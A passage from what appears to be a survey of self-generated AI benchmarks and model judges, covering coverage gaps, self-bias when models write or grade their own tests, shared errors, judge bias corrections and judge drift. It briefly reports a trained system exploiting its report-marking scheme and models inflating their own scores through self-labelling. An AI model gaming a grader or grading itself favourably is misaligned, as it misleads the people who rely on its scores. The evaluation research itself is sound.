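All these checks apply only to tasks that a model has already proposed, so they can't reveal important tasks that it left out, which is the coverage problem. A model proposes tasks based on what it has learned, so it may miss the change that makes its knowledge out of date.

Suppose a share $q$ of the tasks that a model proposes are of a particular kind. The chance that $n$ independent proposals include none of that kind is

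$$(1-q)^n$$

If a kind of task makes up 1% of users' requests but only one in 10,000 of the tasks a model writes, a test of 1,000 model-written tasks has a 90% chance of leaving it out. A random sample of 1,000 real requests would almost certainly include it, with ten examples on average. If the model never writes that kind of task, a longer test will still leave it out.

Removing duplicates encourages a model to propose more varied tasks, but the check only compares new tasks with those already in the archive. In Automated Capability Discovery, about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds. Repeated runs produced similar collections of tasks. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method describes a model consistently, but a task-writing model that overlooked the same areas in every run would also produce similar collections.

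Using a different model to write the tasks revealed new areas. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tasks and GPT-4o answered them, the system found 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups. They covered many of the same topics as the tasks GPT-4o wrote for itself, but also included more unusual ones, such as inventing a language for a species that navigates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several models to write tasks. That should help, but models trained on similar data probably miss some of the same areas. Unusual tasks also aren't necessarily important, since few users may need them.

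Even when an AI system starts from a good benchmark, the tests it writes can cover a different mix of skills. In TRACE, tasks classified as mainly testing multimodal skills, such as understanding images, fell from 17.1% of the original GAIA to 4.8% after one round. The executor builds tasks from explorations it completes, so the process may favour the kinds of task the executor is good at. Scores on the new tasks therefore reflect the change in skills as well as the higher difficulty.

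A model can find things about another system that were not in its own training data. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, but it found failures in a version of Llama 3 released in July 2024, including a logic puzzle that sent Llama into an endless loop, because it had access to Llama's answers. To find out that a law, a price or a piece of software has changed, a model needs up-to-date information about the world.

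Some newer systems use tools to get information that the model lacks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) attributes earlier methods' weak performance on open-domain questions to a lack of diverse data and tools, and trains a proposer and solver that can use search. *Agent0* also describes existing methods as limited by what the model can already do, and adds tools. But the model still has to choose what to search for, and it may not look up a rule if it already has an answer, even a wrong one.

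### Free invention or outside material

Yang and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to get training data: select it from existing sources, gather it by acting in an environment, or generate it from what the model has already learned. This distinction is also useful for tests, because the source of a task affects what the test can detect.

When a model generates tasks freely, it can produce an almost unlimited number at little expense. These tasks can combine skills in ways not found in any document or user request, which makes them useful for finding unexpected failures. But the mix of tasks reflects the model's tendencies, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well the system would handle users' actual requests.

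Recent documents can supply facts that the model never learned. If the test writer takes both the question and the answer from a dated document, the answer doesn't depend on the model's memory, and people can check it later. But the documents may have little to do with what users ask, as with ArxivRoll's research papers. They can also be wrong or out of date.

Usage records show what people actually ask for and how often, so they are the best source for the mix of tasks. To turn a recorded conversation into a test item, the test writer has to work out what the user wanted, recreate the starting conditions and find a way to check the result. The system's original answer can't simply become the stored answer, even if the user seemed satisfied. Usage records can also underrepresent the system's weaknesses, because people stop asking for help with things it does badly. And they may contain private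 information, which the test writer has to remove.

Combining these sources makes sense because usage records can set the mix of topics, current documents can supply the answers, and freely invented tests may expose problems that the other two would not reveal. To measure how much each source adds, researchers could give the same model the same budget with each kind of material, then see which test best predicts its performance on new requests checked by experts.

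### A rule that changes after training

Suppose a shop gave refunds for up to 30 days after purchase, then shortened the limit to 14 days in March. Its AI assistant finished training in January and writes a test for itself in May. The test has 40 questions, one for each day from 1 to 40 after the purchase, and each asks whether a customer who returns an item that day can get a refund. The assistant also writes a program from memory to check the answers, and the program approves every refund up to day 30.

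The assistant applies the old 30-day rule, so it scores 40 out of 40 on the test. But under the new rule, customers who return items on days 15 to 30 no longer qualify. The assistant is wrong on those 16 questions, so its real accuracy is 24 out of 40, or 60%. A competing assistant that knows the new rule would answer all 40 correctly but would score only 60% on this test. The test still looks sound because every question is clear and different from the others, and the program gives the same result each time it runs.

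Asking ten copies of the assistant to vote wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they all learned the same rule. If they all agree, R-Zero's formula gives the question a reward of zero and the system discards it as too easy. Absolute Zero's formula also gives no reward for a task the solver always passes. Both methods focus on questions the model is unsure about, so they can remove the ones it answers confidently but incorrectly.

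TRACE's replay might not help either. If the recorded solution contains only the remembered 30-day rule and some arithmetic, the validator will reproduce the wrong answer. The method works much better if the solution includes opening the shop's current refund policy, because the executor would then see the 14-day limit before writing the question.

The shop can avoid the problem by giving the test writer its current policy and requiring the checking program to take the limit from that policy. It can also have software compare each new version of the policy with the previous one and prompt the model to write questions about any differences, so nobody has to guess which rule will change. In this case, the comparison would lead to questions about days 15 to 30, and the assistant would get all 16 wrong.

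## Do models score higher on tests they wrote?

The shop's assistant scored 100% on its own test, although only 60% of its answers were correct. Self-bias is the advantage a model gains when it writes or grades its own test. A high score alone doesn't show self-bias, because the model may have written easy questions.

### Measuring the advantage

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, allow for easy questions by comparing the model with a group of reference models that take the same test. If $a$ is the model's score and $\bar r$ is the reference models' average, its self-bias is

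$$\mathcal{B} = \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{\bar r_{\text{own}}} - \frac{a_{\text{human}}}{\bar r_{\text{human}}}$$

where "own" is the test the model wrote and "human" is a test of the same ability that people wrote. Suppose a model scores 80% on its own test, where the reference models average 64%, and 70% on the human test, where they average 60%. Its self-bias is $1.25 - 1.167$, or about 0.08. On a test where the reference models average 60%, that is worth about 5 points.

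Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write tests of mathematics and language understanding and supply the answers. The models then took one another's tests. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These figures are probably a little low, because each model was compared with an average of the same seven models, which its own inflated score raised.

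The human-written tests are also an imperfect baseline. A statistical check found signs of contamination for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. If the model in the example had seen some of the human items and scored 75% instead of 70%, both ratios would be 1.25 and it would appear to have no self-bias. Contamination can therefore hide self-bias in one model and exaggerate it in the others.

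### Why wrong answers matter most

Yuan and colleagues then looked for three causes by changing one part of the test at a time.

| Cause | What they changed | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The model supplied the answers to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of subject | The model wrote the questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
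| Style | The model reworded human-written questions but the human answers stayed | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong labels (incorrect stored answers) account for 67% of the three effects combined in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These shares are approximate because the effects overlap and add up to more than the total self-bias.

Wrong labels matter so much because a model that stores a wrong answer when writing a test tends to give the same answer when taking it. Suppose 12% of the stored answers are wrong. The model that wrote the test repeats the wrong answer on 70% of those questions, while an equally able model happens to give it on 20%. The wrong labels then add 8.4 percentage points to the first model's score and 2.4 to the second's.

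Yuan and colleagues also prove that self-labelling can't lower the average score. Let $p_i(y)$ be the chance that model $i$ gives answer $y$ to a question. If it labels the question and later answers it independently, the two answers match with probability $\sum_y p_i(y)^2$. If model $j$ supplies the label, the probability is $\sum_y p_i(y)\,p_j(y)$. Let $E_{\text{self}}$ be the average match when each of $T$ models labels its own test, and $E_{\text{any}}$ the average when the labeller is drawn at random from all $T$. Then

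$$E_{\text{self}} - E_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i,j,y}\bigl(p_i(y) - p_j(y)\bigr)^2 \ge 0$$

For example, suppose the correct answer is 12. Model A outputs 12 with probability 0.7 and 15 with probability 0.3, while model B outputs 12 with probability 0.7 and 18 with probability 0.3. A matches its own label 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$) but matches B's only 49% of the time. The two are equally accurate, and A's extra 9 points come from repeating its wrong answer.

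The proof covers the average over all the models, so an individual model can still score lower on its own labels than on another model's. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time matches its own labels 52% of the time. It would match 60% of the labels from a model that always answers A.

When software computes the answers, wrong labels no longer affect the scores, but a model can still benefit from choosing the questions. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had six models set one another multiple-choice questions about the output of a piece of code, and ran the code to get the answers. The advantage became clear when they kept only the questions that the model that wrote them answered correctly more than 55% of the time. Of the five models with any questions left, four did best on their own questions relative to their rivals, and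 the fifth came close. Part of this advantage comes from the filter, which removes a model's own failures but not its rivals'.

Keeping the questions that a model fails should lower its score on its own test. In the teacher and student design, GPT-4o made its problems harder until it failed them. Yoa and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet then had the highest average on GPT-4o's test. They conclude that authorship gave no family of models a systematic advantage, though an advantage would have been surprising with this filter.

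### When the author also grades

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so a model that writes the test may also have to grade it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this with translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for each of six translation directions, four into English (from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo) and two from English (into Bemba and Aymara). All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote each text graded its translations from 1 to 6. The researchers then converted the grades into ranks for each text, with 1 as the best.

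The table shows the average ranks for the four directions into English.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked first on the test it wrote. One way to avoid this effect is to compare each pair of models only on the third model's test. Gemini then scores higher than both other models, and GPT-4.1 scores slightly higher than Claude. Claude comes last, although it led by the widest margin on its own test.

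Xu and colleagues measure self-bias as a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means the model ranks better on its own test. To separate the effect of writing the test from the effect of grading it, they had an independent metric grade translations of the model-written texts, and had the models grade translations of human-written texts.

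| The model's job | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

The researchers conclude that the two biases compound, because all three models showed significantly more self-bias when writing and grading than when only writing. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed even more when only grading, so only Claude showed more self-bias doing both jobs than doing either alone. The comparison with grading alone is inexact because the texts were different.

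Xu and colleagues attribute much of the writing bias to repetitive text in languages the models handle poorly. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba, the same phrases recurred at least ten times. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated a single word dozens of times, then translated the passage into a sensible English sentence about "various other activities". Another model that translated the repetition faithfully could get a lower grade. Repetition can't explain Claude's large overall bias, because none of Claude's texts had it.

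The main exception was Kurdish, where Gemini's self-bias was only 0.005. The researchers suggest that models were trained on more Kurdish than Bemba, Aymara or Luo and can write it with more variety. But GPT-4.1 and Claude still had self-biases of 0.150 and 0.425 in Kurdish. When the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias never exceeded 0.15, and some models ranked themselves lower than their rivals did.

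In a check on a different task, the three models wrote open-ended questions in the style of Chatbot Arena, answered them and graded the answers. Xu and colleagues describe the self-bias in English and Korean as near zero. This is accurate for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 favoured itself by about 0.2 in both languages, almost as much as in Bemba. Writing in a well-known language seems to reduce self-bias more for some models than for others.

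### Every author against every test-taker

Giving every model every other model's test, as well as its own, can separate self-bias from difficulty. Without that comparison, a model may seem to do well on its own test only because that test is easier. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 0.951 and 0.882 on a retrieval measure when GPT models had made the data, but 0.564 when Claude had made it. Because only GPT-5 was tested in this comparison, the results cannot rule out that Claude's data was harder for every model.

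*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tested six models on whether a given version of a software package meets a stated requirement. Claude, GPT and Gemini models proposed 60 items each, and 60 more came from official test suites. Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers and kept an item only when two independently written programs agreed on the answer. No model did significantly better on its own family's items than on those from the other two families. Gemini did significantly worse, scoring 70.0% on its own family's items and 83.9% on those from the other two.

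This fits the finding that wrong labels cause most self-bias, but it is weak evidence that no self-bias remained. With only 60 items per family, even GPT-4.1's 10-point advantage on GPT items wasn't statistically significant. The five Claude and GPT models all scored higher on their own family's items, while Gemini scored lower on its own. This pattern could occur without self-bias if Gemini wrote the hardest items.

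Comparing the gap between two models on each test removes the effect of difficulty. Suppose A beats B by 10 points on A's test but trails by 2 points on B's test. If $g$ is A's real lead and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the advantages of authorship, then

$$g + h_A = 10, \qquad g - h_B = -2$$

Subtracting gives $h_A + h_B = 12$, so each model gains an average of 6 points from having written the test. If the two advantages are equal, A's real lead, $g$, is 4 points. We can't tell from two tests whether they are equal, but a third author's test can help by providing a direct estimate of $g$.

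With more models, a regression can serve the same purpose. *DevBench* (2026) used three models from different developers to write 684 programming items each. It adjusted for each test-taker's strength and the difficulty of each author's items, and found no systematic advantage for models from the author's family. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a larger table, with six authors and ten test-takers in most subjects, and found mostly modest family effects that were not always positive. But it compared each model's average on its own family's tests with its average on the others, so differences in difficulty could still affect the results.

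### What the remedies achieve

Yuan and colleagues tried several remedies together. The models writing the tests first pooled their ideas for topics, then reworded one another's questions. Each model saw the others' answers before deciding on the final label. The researchers then combined the models' tests into one. The table shows the results in mathematics, with the correlation between model scores on the generated and human tests.

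| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with human test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| Shared topics only | 0.118 | 0.789 |
| Cross-paraphrasing only | 0.107 | 0.795 |
| Label checks only | 0.111 | 0.830 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| All three, with equal pooling | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| All three, with weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Wrong labels are the main cause of self-bias, yet label checks reduced it surprisingly little, probably because they corrected few labels. Label accuracy, as judged by o3-mini, rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and the original author still made the final decision.

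Most of the reduction in models' advantage on their own items came from pooling, largely through dilution. If four models contribute equally, each wrote a quarter of the items, so an 8-point advantage on its own items becomes 2 points overall. If all four have the same advantage, it cancels out when they are compared with each other, but a new model that wrote none of the items starts 2 points behind. A fairer design would leave out each model's own items when comparing it with others, or use items from authors that aren't being tested.

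Weighted pooling starts with equal weights and calculates each model's combined score. It then gives more weight to the tests whose results correlate best with the combined scores, and repeats this until the weights stop changing. Across three subjects and two ways of generating tests, the full method raised the average correlation with human tests from 0.655 to 0.833 and cut self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009, using about 30% more tokens. Equal weights alone produced most of the improvement in mathematics, so a test maker could reasonably skip the weighting.

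More varied text also reduces the writing bias, but it doesn't correct a biased grader. Xu and colleagues selected the 50 texts from each model that least resembled its other texts, and compared them with the 50 most repetitive. With the independent metric as grader, self-bias shrank from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude. When the models graded the translations themselves, Claude's self-bias was still −0.600 on the varied texts, and GPT-4.1's hardly changed.

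### Errors that all the authors share

Pooling can't remove mistakes that all the authors make. The self-bias formula can't detect them either, because a wrong label that raises every model's score by the same proportion leaves the ratios unchanged. A pooled test can therefore have a self-bias of zero and still mark correct answers wrong.

Choosing authors from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate is

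$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. Reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the shared error rate, the share of false claims that both accept, from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each model's error rate lowers it to 2.0%. These correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families (0.36) and between them (0.26), using signals from inside the models. The shared error rate they measured was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With a second way of reading the signals, the shared error rate was slightly higher between families than within them.

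Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed the same 17 (5.2%). If those models had voted on the stored answers, the answers to all 17 would have been wrong. The observed rate of shared failure was more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models predicted, though the true rate is uncertain with so few cases.

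SemVerBench includes an example of a mistake that models share. In Cargo, the package manager for the Rust programming language, the requirement ">1" means version 2.0.0 or later. Models commonly accept version 1.0.5, apparently because they treat ">1" as "later than 1.0.0". On 27 items that test this kind of rule, all six models scored about 60%, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 56%. If the answer key had been set by a vote among the six, it could easily have included their mistake. Chen and Liu caught it because they took the answers from software that implements the rule.

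## Can a model grade itself or its rivals?

For many tasks, no software can determine the right answer, so test makers often use a model to grade answers. Sometimes they use the model that wrote the test, which can then benefit from both writing and grading it. How reliable the grades are depends on the information the grader has.

### Checks, reference answers and judgement

An executable check is a program that tests the result directly, for example by running the submitted code or by looking up whether an agent booked a meeting. It grades the same work the same way, whoever produced it. It also works well for stronger systems, because checking is often easier than solving. A short program can confirm that a school timetable has no clashes, even if the programmer could not have made the timetable. But someone has to write a new check for each new kind of task, and the check covers only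 what that person thought of.

A reference answer is a correct answer stored in advance, so the judge only has to decide whether the model's answer matches it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving judges a reference answer because this makes them rely less on their own knowledge. In Tamhane and colleagues' study of data questions, the judge agreed with the experts about twice as often when it had a reference answer. However, each new task needs its own reference answer, and even a perfect judge will grade incorrectly if that answer is outdated.

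A model can grade by judgement alone, reading the question and deciding whether an answer is good or which of two answers is better. This works on a new task without preparation, which makes it attractive for refreshed and self-generated tests. But it also depends most on the grader's ability and preferences. Epoch AI, for instance, found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

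### How a judge distorts scores

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, define judge bias as the difference between the score a judge gives a system and its true score. Let $b$ be the share of the system's answers that are really correct. Let $p$ be the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and $q$ the share of wrong answers that it fails. Then

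$$\text{judge bias} = (1-q)(1-b) - (1-p)\,b$$

A model judge raises a system's score when it passes wrong answers and lowers it when it fails correct ones. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and fails 80% of wrong ones. A system with a true score of 70% gets 69%, because the two kinds of error almost cancel. A system with a true score of 40% gets 48%.

This judge shrinks a gap of 30 points to 21, but the better system is still ahead. If $p$ and $q$ are the same for every system, the judge multiplies every gap by $p + q - 1$, here 0.7, so any judge better than chance keeps the order. The order can change when the error rates differ between systems, for example because the judge favors one system's style or misjudges its longer arguments.

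A judge's rate of agreement with experts, which people often cite in its defense, doesn't show which way its errors go. On MT-Bench, where experts compare two models' replies to the same request, agreement was 85%. A judge that passes or fails answers with the same rate of agreement would raise a system's score by 15 points if all its errors were wrongly passed answers, or lower it by 15 if they were all wrongly failed ones.

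Suppose system A has a true score of 80% and system B has 55%. The judge agrees with the experts on 85% of each system's answers, but all its errors count against A and in favour of B. A then gets 65% and B gets 70%. For an agreement rate $r$, the order is certain only if the true scores differ by more than

$$2(1-r)$$

which is 30 points for 85% agreement. To guarantee the order of two systems 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99% for both. This is a worst case, and most judges won't have such lopsided errors. But leading systems are often only a point or two apart, so even slightly lopsided errors can reverse them.

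A judge weaker than the systems it grades can produce this reversal without favouritism. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the judge's answers serve as the key. The judge gets 70 right. System A gets those 70 and 10 more right, and system B gets those 70 and 20 more right.

| | Truly correct | Both correct | Both wrong | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 70 | 20 | 90 |
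| System B | 90 | 70 | 10 | 80 |

A model acting as judge marks another system down for every question that the system gets right and the judge gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking of systems always reverses on such questions if the systems are right wherever the judge is right. Real systems don't meet this condition exactly, but the effect still appears in practice. When Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, supplied the answer key for the ten best models on a public leaderboard, their ranking changed considerably.

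### Correcting a judge with a few labels

An evaluator can measure the bias and subtract it. Experts provide ground-truth labels for a random sample of $n$ answers, and the judge grades those as well as a much larger number, $N$. If $s_i$ is the expert's verdict on answer $i$ (1 for a pass and 0 for a fail) and $\tilde{s}_i$ is the judge's, the corrected score is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (s_i - \tilde{s}_i)$$

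Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. On average, the corrected score equals the true one, however biased the judge is.

Suppose experts grade 200 of a strong system's answers and pass 180 of them, or 90%. The judge wrongly fails 14 of those 180 and wrongly passes 8 of the other 20, so it passes 174, or 87%. It is therefore 3 points too harsh. If it passes 85% of another 10,000 answers, the corrected score is 88%.

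Here the correction makes the estimate less precise. The experts' 90% has a standard error of 2.1 points, while the corrected 88% has a standard error of 2.4, because estimating the judge's bias adds more noise than the 10,000 verdicts remove. A weighted average of the two estimates is more precise than either. The best weights give about 41% to the corrected score, producing an estimate of 89.2% with a standard error of 1.9 points. Experts alone would need about 254 labels to reach that precision, so the 10,000 judge verdicts save about 54 expert labels.

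The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues shows that this can't get much better for strong systems. The most that judge verdicts can multiply the value of the labels is

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the system is correct, $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The judge then at best doubles the value of the labels, so 200 labels do the work of at most 400, even with a million judge verdicts.

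This is because a strong system makes few mistakes, and the judge has to find them. If a system fails on 10% of questions, a judge that passes every answer is right 90% of the time but gives no information about the failures. A judge comes close to the limit if it catches every failure and wrongly fails an equal number of good answers. Even then, $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 200 labels combined with the judge's grades are as informative as 360 labels alone.

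The theorem covers every unbiased estimate from randomly chosen labels and pass-or-fail verdicts, so a cleverer formula of that kind won't help, but a better judge will. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four. A judge can be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or when developers have enough data to train a specialized grader. Dividing the answers into groups and correcting each group separately may also help a little.

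Dorner and colleagues checked the factor-of-two limit on two benchmarks by calculating the correlation between judge verdicts and true ones. On MMLU, they used the judge's own answers as the answer key. The possible gain stayed below two, often well below, except when the best models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, although the theorem doesn't require that result. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge and six models tested, the gain came close to two in some cases but never reached it.

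Llama 3.1 405B also graded each answer with a probability instead of a pass or fail. This helped in every case, but the gain stayed below two for the strongest models. The models tested are now old, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the system it grades, so it applies equally to a new judge grading a newer system.

### Each system needs its own correction

Labelling answers from every system is expensive, so an evaluator may want to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. If the judge passes a share $m$ of a system's answers, the true score is

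$$b = \frac{m + q - 1}{p + q - 1}$$

In the earlier example, this turns 69% back into 70% and 48% back into 40%. But it works only if $p$ and $q$ are the same for every system. A small denominator also magnifies any error in $p$ or $q$.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested Mistral Large as a judge on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. Mistral Large graded Qwen's answers poorly, with $p + q - 1$ at 0.38, and was almost useless on Gemma's, at 0.09.

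| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared correction | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse, and nothing in its interval indicates that it ranked the wrong model first. The separate correction, a form of prediction-powered inference, ranked the right model first but exaggerated its lead. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost tied, the shared correction again gave Qwen a clear lead, although the judge's quality did not differ significantly between the models.

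Fiedler therefore recommends reporting $p$ and $q$ for each system, with intervals, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor or treats the systems differently. This removes much of the saving in expert labels because, unlike a reference answer, an expert's verdict on one system's essay can't be reused for another's. Testing 12 systems with 200 labels each takes 2,400 labels. If all 12 systems are as good as the judge, combining those labels with the judge's grades gives at most the precision of 4,800 labels alone.

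### Judges go out of date

A judge may become less reliable over time because the answers it grades change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this by using older, weaker models to represent current systems and newer, stronger models to represent future ones. The weak models solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and the strong models solved 42% to 50%.

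The experiment used nine judges, trained from three base models with three training methods. Each judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. All nine judges trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

Strong models' mistakes may be harder to spot, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the judges were out of date. Retraining gives better evidence because it allows a comparison of two judges on the same answers. Judges trained on strong models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on such answers than judges trained on weak models' answers. They also remained usable on the older, weak models' answers, where their accuracy ranged from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above that of judges trained on those answers.

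Training a new judge from scratch isn't always necessary. In a smaller experiment with one of the training methods, Singh and colleagues further trained the old judges on strong models' answers. Two of the three came within a point of judges trained only on strong answers, and the third was 3.3 points behind.

New questions caused larger drops in the judges' performance than new answers did. Nearly all the judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training, by up to 10.2 points, even though the answers came from the same models. This is a problem for refreshed tests, which combine new questions with new systems. The judges in this study were small, specially trained models. A large general-purpose model might hold up better, but that would need to be checked against current answers.

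### A new judge changes the measurement

Replacing an old judge model can change scores even if the answers stay the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed on four datasets and changed only the judge. They tested two upgrade paths: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases of a model from the Chinese company MiniMax.

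Upgrading a judge model to the next version or size brought a significant improvement in only two of 18 comparisons, after correction for multiple tests. Both improvements came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 with the next size up. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, that upgrade raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. On another dataset, the largest Qwen3 was no better than the smallest. A different judge came first on each of the three datasets of paired answers.

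Better judges were less biased, but some bias remained. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 changed 32.0% of its verdicts and the newest MiniMax model changed 14.7%. To reduce this problem, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends running each comparison in both orders and either treating a changed verdict as a tie or sending it to a person.

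Asking the same judge several times hardly helps, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The smallest Qwen3 scored 46.3% on LLMBar with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. Debates between two judges changed accuracy by as much as 31.7 points, but the software counted unreadable first verdicts as votes for answer A and didn't record how often this happened. Some of the improvement may come from how the software handled those verdicts.

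A company that monitors its product with a judge can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product. If its chatbot's average grade falls by 4 points overnight, the chatbot may have got worse, or the judge's provider may have released an unannounced new version. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing a fixed set of old answers that people have already graded into the answers the judge grades. Changes to the chatbot can't affect those old answers, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades changes, the judge must have changed.

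Li's method checks the gap continuously by treating each regraded answer as a small bet that the gap has moved. If nothing has changed, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. The common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new grade doesn't limit false alarms in this way. In Li's experiments, it gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

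When the judge changed from one version of Gemini to another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When the judge got stricter instructions instead, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The change has to show up quickly in the judge's grades of the fixed answers, because otherwise the stricter grades first set off the alarm for a worse product. If both alarms go off close together, the method always attributes them to the judge, so it can miss a product that got worse at the same time.

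The fixed answers also can't reveal the kind of ageing that Singh and colleagues measured. An unchanged judge will give the old answers the same grades as before, even if it can't grade the answers of newer systems. To detect that, the company needs human grades for a sample of recent answers.

### When the grader and the system change together

Some developers now revise the grader as the system improves, because a system that learns from a fixed grader eventually earns the maximum score and has nothing more to learn from it. But if the grader changes too, a rising score may mean that the system has improved or that the grading has become more lenient, so something outside both has to set the standard.

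Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues use human labels to choose graders in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites both its working agents and the agents that grade them. The grader stays fixed between checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the program tests rival graders on examples with known answers and replaces the current grader only if a rival is clearly better. It then deletes all of the old grader's scores, because scores from different graders aren't comparable. In a control run that kept the old scores, new graders barely affected which agents the search favoured. Checkpoints become rarer as the search goes on because regrading takes a lot of compute.

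The program's best AI writer of scientific papers had 40.5% of its papers accepted by a panel of four AI reviewers, compared with 21.8% for a writer trained with a fixed grader. One of the four reviewers came from the program itself, and none was human, so this is weak evidence that the papers were better. The results on mathematical proofs, which have a clearer standard, were mixed. The best evolved system averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built one, but produced fewer proofs worth full marks.

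Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the labelled examples also limit the grader, which can improve only on what those examples measure. If the target distribution shifts, a grader can keep scoring well on the old examples while getting worse at the current tasks.

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use far fewer labels. They build the grader from small detectors, each for one kind of flaw. They adjust the combination until it agrees with ten reference items, then check it against a separate set that was not used in the adjustment. On programming, database queries and report writing, a system that learned from this grader improved 88% to 110% as much as it did with true answers or the best available marking scheme.

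A grader that agreed with all ten reference items could still be wrong on about a quarter of new items, at the usual 95% confidence level. Fitting the grader to those ten makes that agreement even weaker evidence, so the separate set is essential. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards based on the reference items, the grader ended up detecting nothing useful.

The system also learned to exploit the marking scheme for reports. A separate judge revealed the problem, and adding one detector fixed it. Another judge then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs it decided. That judge is also a model, so human readers' preferences would be stronger evidence.

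*CARE* (2026) studies marking schemes that change while a model is being trained, and it provides direct evidence that giving the grader a fixed response for comparison helps. People reviewed 200 of the grader's decisions about whether the model was exploiting the scheme and what rule to add. They agreed with 99.1% of the decisions when the grader had a fixed response and 67.1% when it didn't.

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels at all. The model's weights stay fixed, but its instructions for doing a task and for checking the result both change. The checker has to look for evidence. For a budget spreadsheet, it reads the cells and recalculates the totals, while an earlier version only looked for the right headings. A new checker replaces the old one only if a fixed reviewer finds the new checker's report better supported, regardless of which report the reviewer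 reads first.

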